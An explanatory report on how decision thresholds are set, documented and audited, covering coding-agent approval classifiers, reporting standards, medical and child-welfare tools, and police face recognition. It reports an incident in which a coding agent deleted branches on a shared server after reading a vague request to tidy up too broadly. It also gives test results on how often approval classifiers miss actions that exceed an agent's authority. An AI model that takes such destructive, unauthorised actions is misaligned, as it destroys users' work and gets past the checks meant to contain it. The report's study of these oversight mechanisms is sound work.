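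In September, OpenAI tested Auto-review on its always-on agents, using 30 synthetic cases in each of six categories and 5,000 real requests from staff. It published the results only as charts. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Even a perfect score on the 30 cases in a category would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

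OpenAI's documentation for Auto-review says that the system "improves the default operating point" but is not a guarantee, and that it evaluates only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross a boundary. If the agent overwrites the only copy of a file in a folder it may edit, Auto-review does not review the action.

### Settings chosen by users and employers

Users often loosen these thresholds without meaning to. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many had exempted every program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data, so that rule exempts almost anything the agent might do. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI. Anthropic's auto mode now sets aside such broad rules, so the developer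 overrides a threshold the user may have chosen unknowingly.

Employers and users can also tighten the threshold. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives examples from three Anthropic customers. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each command by hand when working on live systems, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

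Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a prototype that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, much like the two-threshold review described earlier. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their experience is weak evidence about safety, but it shows that the final threshold can differ between two companies using the same software.

### A branch deletion and what Anthropic changed

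Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted shared work after misinterpreting an instruction. Programmers often develop code changes on separate branches, some on their own computers and some on a shared server. According to Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching a pattern and ran a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

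Anthropic built auto mode partly to stop such errors. Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is now unauthorised until the user approves it, so a vague request to tidy up does not permit a mass deletion. Later versions also check whether a project contains unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it. Anthropic doesn't say how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone recovered them.

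The evidence on how well the remedy works is mixed. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases and recommended improvements. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, including on cases Anthropic had not seen.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with much less favourable results. The test had four tasks, including branch cleanup, and 128 scenarios that varied in how specific the request was, how much damage the agent could do and how risky the setting was. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%). The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without a check.

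These scenarios were designed to be hard, and another Claude model judged the actions, with some human verification, so the 81% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. But it suggests that Anthropic's 17% may not hold when instructions are vague, as they were at the start of the branch deletion incident.

### Whether models act on stated costs

A developer might try to set an agent's threshold by telling the model how bad each error would be. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can use such information, in an experiment that applies the cost rule directly.

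The researchers wrote 200 short cases based on 20 public datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and education. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning costs. In a new conversation, they gave it the same case with the costs of both errors and asked for a probability and a decision. In one example, needless support for a student cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should intervene if the probability of dropping out is about 9% or more.

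The researchers used five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds from 9% to 91%. The prompts never stated these thresholds. The researchers also presented each problem in eight ways, for example as a bet or an insurance purchase. With two repetitions, this gave 16,000 decisions for each model and prompt style. They tested six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the kind that an organisation might run on its own computers.

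When the untrained models gave only a short answer, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence had not changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of contradictory decisions to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but the share for smaller models was still 15–50%.

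Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the decision the cost rule required. After training with step-by-step reasoning, three models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the wording was familiar. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new wordings. Models trained to give short answers still erred in 16% to 43% of cases when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form.

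A second experiment replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details. Untrained models giving short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. This matters for agents because a request such as "clean up old branches" states no costs, and a model that doesn't notice they are missing may act when it should ask.

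The experiment measured whether decisions matched a model's own probabilities, not whether those probabilities were accurate. The losses never differed by more than a factor of ten, so the experiment doesn't show how models handle a loss thousands of times worse than a delay. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the leading models were fairly but not perfectly consistent. The results are therefore more a warning about small models than a measurement of the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

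### Why there is no single threshold to inspect

Auto mode has no numerical threshold that an engineer can look up, unlike an implanted defibrillator, which treats a patient at a set heart rate. Auto mode's classifier judges each command by reading the conversation, so it may allow a command in one conversation and block the same command in another because the user phrased the request differently. The classifier's two stages receive the same input except for the final instruction, but the first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless commands, while the two together block 0.4%. Changing the instruction and allowing time to reason can therefore alter how often the classifier blocks commands, as moving a numerical cut-off would in a simpler system.

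Asking the model for a probability and setting a fixed cut-off would not fully solve the problem. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave different probabilities for the same evidence when the prompt mentioned costs, so a 90% cut-off could require stronger evidence under one prompt than under another. A model's trained tendency to ask before acting is even harder to inspect, because it is spread across the weights and not written in any instruction.

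Inspectors can instead measure how often the system makes each type of error on a fixed set of cases, as the 1997 goals require for public defibrillators. Those rates apply only to one version of the model, one set of instructions and one mix of cases, so any record of the threshold should include all three. If a developer updates the model, the threshold may change even though nobody has edited a setting.

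## What rules and reporting standards require on record

After a death, an investigator needs to know what the threshold was, why someone chose it and who approved it. Most documentation standards cover the value and the reason, at least on paper, but almost none require a name. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, does not explicitly require even the value. (Performance rules, such as the US braking standard and the 1997 defibrillator goals, limit errors without requiring manufacturers to explain their thresholds.)

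### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a summary of one or two pages with each trained model. Its template has a field for decision thresholds, where developers should give the values and explain why they were chosen. Ideally, readers of a digital card could move a slider to see how performance changes with the threshold. The template also has a field for the person or organisation that developed the model, so that readers can look for conflicts of interest, but it has no field for whoever chose the threshold.

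Developers should also list all the error rates and explain which ones they gave priority. In Mitchell and colleagues' surveillance example, the people running a camera system may care most about missed targets, while the people being watched may care most about false detections. Developers who explain their priority come close to stating how much worse they consider one type of error than the other.

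The two sample cards in the paper are less informative than the template. One, for software that detects smiles, gives error rates at a threshold of 0.5. It notes that all four error rates there lie between 0.04 and 0.14, but doesn't explain why 0.5 is better than 0.4. The other, for a model that scores how toxic online comments are, has no threshold because its only performance measure doesn't depend on one. That is defensible for a tool that helps human moderators, and the card warns against fully automated moderation. But a customer who ignored the warning and used the scores to delete comments would have no guidance on where to set the threshold.

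Model cards rarely report a decision threshold. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, rearranged 48 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to fit a template with a threshold field. That field was empty in 45 cards, more than any other field, while only seven cards lacked performance measures. The researchers had picked popular models with cards of at least 1,000 words, so the average card is unlikely to be better. However, many of the 48 models generate text, images or speech and have no yes-or-no threshold to report, so the result does not show how often developers leave out a threshold that exists.

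Some of the missing information may be available elsewhere. When Toma and colleagues had a language model write new cards from each model's files and research papers, it filled in the threshold field for 15 models, up from three. Some of those entries could be wrong, since nearly half of the new cards contained at least one error.

Developers commonly publish test results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face model cards included evaluation metrics, while about 65 included any safety evaluation, and those evaluations were often superficial. Model cards are voluntary, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write them.

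### Reporting guidelines for medical studies

Medical researchers have more detailed checklists. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced a 2015 version, has 27 items for studies that develop or test models for predicting a diagnosis or outcome. Under it, researchers who turn a model's probabilities into yes-or-no classifications should explain how they identified the threshold and why they classified patients that way.

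Under the 2015 STARD checklist, researchers studying diagnostic accuracy must report the cut-off for a positive result, the reason for it, and whether they fixed it in advance or explored different cut-offs afterwards. The timing would have mattered in the PhysioNet competition, where the scoring program selected the cut-offs afterwards. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, published in 2021, set out plans for an AI version, STARD-AI. It argued that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without guidelines suited to AI, which made studies hard to judge and compare.

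These checklists don't require researchers to name the person who chose the threshold, though a study's authors are at least publicly responsible for it. A bigger limitation is that the checklists apply to studies, not to products in use, so a hospital can install the same model with a different threshold and publish nothing.

### FDA guidance on medical devices

Manufacturers who want to sell a medical device in the United States may have to explain its threshold to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guide to marketing applications, recommends that they explain "how any thresholds (e.g., operating points) were determined". It also recommends that they report performance at each operating point if a device has several, including for subgroups of patients, with confidence intervals.

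The draft is most specific about thresholds that customers can change. The manufacturer should describe who makes that choice, what training they need, and whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a hospital network. Users should also be able to tell which operating point is active. For example, a nurse reassured by a quiet alarm needs to know if someone has raised its threshold.

These recommendations cover the threshold's value and the reason for it well. They identify who chooses the threshold only when customers can change it, and then only by role, such as clinician or administrator. The manufacturer should also record any differences between the version it tested and the version it sells, partly so that FDA staff can tell whether anyone adjusted the model to suit the test data.

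None of this is compulsory. The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Even after the FDA finalizes it, manufacturers may take a different approach that satisfies the law.

Thresholds can also shift after approval. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can then make them without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, as Yoo (2025) reports. These plans help investigators because they record changes before anyone makes them. But a plan that mentions only retraining the model would leave out how retraining affects error rates at the same cut-off.

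The FDA is still deciding what to require of devices based on generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper for comment (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports a proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Both factors help determine how much evidence to demand, but a single rating for "incorrect output" would hide whether the manufacturer chose to reduce wrongful actions or missed ones.

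### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect in July. The amendment's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

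No article of the AI Act explicitly requires a provider, the company that develops a system, to state the system's decision threshold. The closest provision is in Article 15, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Article 15 requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. A provider might try to satisfy this with the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds without identifying any of them.

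Article 13 gives regulators a better argument for demanding disclosure of the threshold. Where applicable, the instructions must contain the information a deployer, such as a hospital, needs to interpret the system's output, and a hospital can hardly interpret a "yes" without knowing how strong the evidence had to be.

Under Article 9, on risk management, providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. These thresholds determine whether a system passes the test, not when it acts, but a pass mark for one error rate restricts the cut-off for acting as a cap does. Providers must also reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. As with accuracy, the Act gives no figure for "acceptable" and leaves the first judgement to the provider.

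The reason for a threshold belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider must prepare before selling the system and then keep up to date. Its required contents, listed in Annex IV, include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. A provider could hardly describe those trade-offs honestly without discussing the threshold. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

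Annex IV also comes closest of the standards to requiring a name, because the people responsible must sign and date the test reports. But an engineer can truthfully sign a report of error rates at a threshold somebody else chose. The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that check compliance, so a bereaved family would probably need an investigator or a court to obtain it.

When a remote biometric system matches a face in a crowd to a watchlist, the Act requires at least two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The system's logs must identify the people who check the match. An investigator could therefore find out from the logs who confirmed a false match, but not who decided how similar two faces had to be to count as a match.

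Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to make it possible for people to override the system or bring it to a safe halt. That could prevent the system from taking a wrongful action if there is enough time, but not from failing to act when it should have.

Most of the systems in earlier sections fall outside these duties. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes. Cars come under separate vehicle laws, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. Coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act covers many medical devices with AI, but the amendment allows the European Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where existing product laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

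### Timers, caps and filters

Model cards and TRIPOD+AI describe the model, but a timer or a force cap is usually in the software around it, so it is easy to leave out. An engineer who thinks of a one-second delay as a way to make the ride smoother is also unlikely to list it under "decision thresholds". A card for the model in Uber's test car could have been complete and accurate without mentioning that the car suppressed braking in an emergency.

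Under the FDA's draft, manufacturers would probably disclose more of these settings. The draft recommends that they describe any processing of the model's output, which would include a rule that an abnormal reading must last 60 seconds before an alarm sounds. But they could describe that rule without explaining why they chose 60 seconds or how many emergencies the device misses because of the wait.

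The EU's duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, but they cover the whole system, which should include its timers. Whether a system is high-risk can depend on whether it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property. According to the amendment's preamble, the provider determines this purpose, and systems meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance have no safety function. A provider might therefore present software that filters out needless stops as a convenience feature. The definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people, so a filter that can block an emergency stop should still qualify. Even then, the provider has to recognise the filter as a design choice that needs explaining.

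A better approach would require developers to list every setting that can delay, weaken or block the action, and to measure error rates on the complete system with those settings on. Uber's list would have included the one-second delay and the limits on braking force. The list for a coding agent would include any rule that lets commands run without a check.

### A sample record

The record below is for an invented system that floods a ship's engine room with carbon dioxide when its sensors indicate a fire. The gas smothers the fire but can suffocate anyone in the room. Each sensor alert is one case, and the error rates come from the strict operating point in the earlier worked example.

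| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| System | Engine-room gas release, model version 4.2, for cargo ships |
| Threshold | Release at a score of 87 or more out of 100. The score ranks alerts and is not a probability. |
| Other settings that affect release | A siren sounds for 20 seconds first. Tests included this delay. |
| Wrongful releases | 5 in 10,000 alerts without a fire: 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.12%) |
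| Missed fires | 120 in 200 alerts with a fire: 60% (53% to 67%) |
| Prevalence | Fire in 2% of alerts, from the fleet's records |
| Cost ratio | One wrongful release is as bad as 9 missed fires, because the gas can kill and the crew can still release it by hand if the system misses a fire. |
| Total harm per 10,000 alerts, in missed fires | 164 |
| Alternatives rejected | Threshold of 60 (harm 501); threshold of 35 (harm 4,430); no automatic release (harm 200) |
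| Approver and date | Jan Brandsma, director of fleet safety, 3 March 2026 |
| Conditions for review | Any wrongful release; any change to the model, sensors or siren delay; fires below 1.1% or above 12% of alerts; otherwise by 3 March 2027 |

The cost rule sets the limits on prevalence. If fires made up less than 1.1% of alerts, having no automatic release would do less harm, and if they made up more than about 12%, a threshold of 60 would be better.

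If the gas later kills a mechanic, the investigator could ask Brandsma why he did not wait for more tests. At his own cost ratio, automatic release does more good than harm only if the wrongful release rate is below about 0.09%, and the tests had not ruled out a rate of 0.12%. The investigator could also check whether anyone had shortened the siren delay since Brandsma approved it.

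## Audits of thresholds in use

An auditor can ask how well a model separates the cases that call for action from the rest, or whether the people who run it chose a sensible threshold. These questions need separate tests, because a good model can have a badly chosen threshold, and changing the threshold can't fix a model that separates cases poorly. Outsiders have examined three systems in daily use: a hospital alarm for sepsis, a tool for screening reports of child neglect, and the software British police use to search custody photographs for a face. In all three, the software raises an alert or makes a recommendation, and a person decides what to do.

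### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic suggests a range of alert thresholds, and each hospital picks its own. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, set its threshold at 6.

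In June 2021, researchers at the university published what they described as the first independent validation. It covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers were independent of Epic but affiliated with the hospital, so they could see every patient's scores and what happened to patients who never triggered an alert.

At the threshold of 6, Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Only 12% of them, about 840, had sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, so it found only 33% of those who had it. The false positive rate was 17%.

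Doctors had already recognised many of the cases the model found. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most. To reach each of them, staff would have had to check about 37 others. Since untreated sepsis can kill, those extra checks might be justified if staff carried them out. But the model rescores patients all day, so the same patient can trigger many alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports the study's finding that staff who respond to every alert and look for sepsis in the next four hours would evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

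Epic replied that the researchers had "picked a low threshold value", suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). However, the hospital itself used the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more.

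The reply also doesn't address the main finding, which doesn't depend on the threshold. When one patient with sepsis and one without are picked at random, the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic claimed 76% to 83% in its documents.

Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases hospitals had billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic had used a different definition and that its analysis was not wrong.

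A later University of Michigan study supports the stricter approach. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it was given only data from before patients with sepsis received tests or treatment. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If so, many of its correct alerts would have come too late to help.

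### What happened to the sepsis threshold

When the University of Michigan publicised a second study after the 2021 audit, its hospital was still using a threshold of 6 for inpatients, and many other hospitals were using 5 or 6 (University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at an unchanged threshold of 6 before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained in hospital were sicker, so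 the extra alerts may have been as accurate as before, though nurses still had to deal with them.

In a presentation published by the Ohio Hospital Association (2024), a hospital committee describes testing its threshold before use by running the model in the background for nine months. The hospital also ran a randomised trial of the alerts. In the emergency department, a threshold of 5 would have raised fewer than 12 alerts a day on average and found 89.5% of sepsis cases. That sensitivity is far above Michigan's 33%, probably because the two studies covered different patients and may have defined sepsis differently. Another hospital could not safely assume that either figure would apply there.

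In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). To compare the health systems, they worked out the threshold at which the model would find 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

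| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But the thresholds differ so much that a vendor could not recommend one number for every hospital. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would find far fewer than 60% of its cases.

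Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, a threshold that finds 60% of the remaining cases would find about 42% of all sepsis cases. The first-hour rule therefore works as an implicit threshold, and testing the model's scores alone would not reveal its effect.

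False alarms also remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of the second version, reports that 14.5% of patients flagged at a threshold of 25 had sepsis. Of the individual scores above that threshold, only about 4% were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital therefore has to know which percentage a vendor is quoting.

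By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether any hospital's actual threshold was a good choice or whether the alerts reduced deaths.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected child neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports from 1 to 20 based on records such as jail stays, benefits and mental health treatment. A family may lose a child to foster care after a wrongful investigation, and a child could die if screeners wrongly dismiss a report, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. The tool does not cover reports of abuse or severe neglect,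 because the law requires the county to investigate them.

The county uses two thresholds, and for scores between them the screener sees the score and decides. According to the ACLU of Florida, a score of 18 or more triggers a "High Risk Protocol" if at least one child in the household is under 17, and only a supervisor can then stop the investigation. A score below 11 triggers a "Low Risk Protocol" if no child is under 7. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department says that the low-risk label makes "screen out" the default and that supervisors regularly override both defaults.

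The two accounts differ on the lower threshold, which the county puts at 12 or below. If a family's highest score is 12 and the children are all over 7, the default under the county's rule is not to investigate, but under the ACLU's description the screener would see only the score. The county may have changed the rule between versions of the tool, and a dated list of changes would show whether it did.

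The county argues that staff decided inconsistently before the tool was introduced. They dismissed 27% of the highest-risk reports and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Those figures support giving screeners a score, and perhaps setting defaults, but they do not explain why the upper threshold should be 18 rather than 16 or 19. To justify 18, the county would need to compare the harm investigations prevent at each score with the harm they do to families. The age rule does reflect such a judgement, presumably that ignoring a report is more dangerous when the child is small.

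The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that has challenged such tools, audited the design. Its audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, argues that the developers made policy decisions that appeared technical. For example, they used a cut-off that the audit calls "rather arbitrary" to select the facts about a family that the model would use. That cut-off could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis or a history of claiming benefits affected the chance of an investigation.

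The auditors also criticised the decision to show screeners only the score of the highest-scoring child. If each child had an independent 10% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with one child would have a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, while a family with four would have a 34% chance. Siblings share much of their history, so the real difference would be smaller, but larger families would still face a lower threshold in practice. The auditors found that this choice could have led to unequal treatment of Black families. They could not establish whether it did because they had no data on the families the tool had actually scored. Instead they applied the model to records from before its launch, as the county and the developers had also done.

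The tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, not whether the child will be harmed. An audit that compares scores only with foster placements would therefore miss some of the worst errors of both kinds, because a high score counts as correct even if the county removed the child needlessly, and a low score counts as correct even if the child suffered at home and nobody intervened.

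*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used data from the deployed tool to examine how Allegheny's call workers responded when it displayed erroneous scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This suggests that the middle band and the overrides provide some protection, at least when workers have other information about the family. It does not show whether 18 is the right upper threshold.

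### Face recognition in the Police National Database

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by the German company Cognitec, returns the images whose similarity to the photograph exceeds a threshold. A trained operator and an investigating officer then check them. Matching errors can make an innocent person a suspect or leave an offender unidentified.

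The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody images. It ran 3,513 searches in which the person's image was in the database and 3,914 in which it was not. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports these results, where a false match means that a search for someone not in the database returned at least one image:

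| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all searches | White people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software produced false matches in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of searches for white women. The hundredfold ratio is imprecise because 0.1% of the several hundred searches for white women is only about one false match. However, the laboratory found that chance could not plausibly explain the difference between white people and the other groups.

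Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different disparity. The software then found 98% of correct matches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A miss benefits an unidentified offender, but not a missing or dead person whom the police are trying to identify.

A false match harms someone already in the database, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of recent arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would account for 9% of the top false matches. White men made up 69% of the arrests but would account for 29% of the top false matches.

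Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing nationally, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

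The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced leads by three-quarters, from 56% to 14%, but the published figures count possible matches rather than correct ones, so the number of useful leads lost is unknown. In the laboratory's tests, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the lost leads were false. But security-camera images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, and a poor image lowers the score of a correct match, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct leads. The police could have found out by following up searches from before and after the change.

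The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software found over 99% of correct matches at the setting the police use. Based on the laboratory's results, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

The size of the reduction matters a great deal. If half of all searches are for people in the database, then on the laboratory's figures, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 adds about 0.4 false matches for each extra correct one, but lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 adds about 37. The first change is easy to defend if officers check every match, while the second is justified only if a missed match is at least about 37 times as bad as a false one. The real ratios will differ because police images are worse and the real database is about 100 times as large, which gives each search more chances to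 produce a false match.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. The laboratory tested only the software, not the manual checks that the Home Office cites as the safeguard, so its results do not measure how many false matches those checks catch.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, also learned of the bias late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

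The government's main remedy is a better model. Cognitec says that later versions of its software have much less bias than the one in the database (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) has also tested. The Home Office said that police could use this algorithm at settings with no significant demographic differences. It expected the algorithm to enter service in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says that forces can introduce it from 2027. The government also plans to require independent tests of bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using such technology. The announcement does not mention publishing thresholds.

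Police have been more open about thresholds for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6, which ID Tech Wire reports is also the default in the force's software. The manufacturer's default became the working threshold, as with implanted defibrillators. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so 0.6 on a live camera may be stricter or looser than 0.8 in the database.

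### How the three audits compare

| | Epic's sepsis model | Allegheny's tool | Police National Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold | The hospital, within the vendor's range | The county | Police chiefs |
| What the auditors could see | Scores and outcomes for all patients | Design documents and records from before the launch | The software, run on test photographs |
| What they tested | The model, and its errors at the hospital's threshold | Design choices that affect who crosses the threshold | Error rates at five thresholds |
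| Did the threshold change? | Not soon after the audit; the hospital had earlier paused the alerts | Possibly: two accounts of the lower threshold differ | Raised, then reversed a month later |

The Michigan audit mainly tested the model. Its results at a threshold of 6 show the effects of the hospital's choice, but testing that choice would also require weighing missed cases against extra work, both at 6 and at other thresholds. The 2026 study of Epic's second version fixed the sensitivity at 60% to compare hospitals, so it tested only the model. The ACLU examined value judgements directly, but its criticisms concern what goes into the score and how the county displays it more than the choice of 18 as the threshold.

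The National Physical Laboratory came closest to testing the choice of threshold because it measured both kinds of error at several settings. It did not assess how bad each error is or what happens after officers check the matches. None of the audits could compare the threshold with a previously recorded judgment of how many times worse one error is than the other, a comparison an investigator could make for the hypothetical fire-suppression system in the previous section.

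### What an auditor needs to see

To test a threshold, an auditor needs the score of every case, including those below the threshold. If the system stores only its alerts, nobody can calculate the effect of a lower threshold. The scores should be those the system produced at the time, since rerunning the model on corrected records may give different results. The auditor also needs the rules for using the score, such as Epic's advice about the first hour or Allegheny's use of the highest-scoring child.

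The auditor then needs outcomes for cases in which the system did not act. An auditor who saw only Michigan's 6,971 flagged patients could have calculated that 12% had sepsis, but not that the model had missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases, because the missed cases were among the 31,484 patients who triggered no alert. If checking all of those patients would take too long, a random sample can be enough. If an auditor reviewed 500 of them and found sepsis in 27, the estimated sensitivity would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 42%, which is precise enough to show that the model misses most cases.

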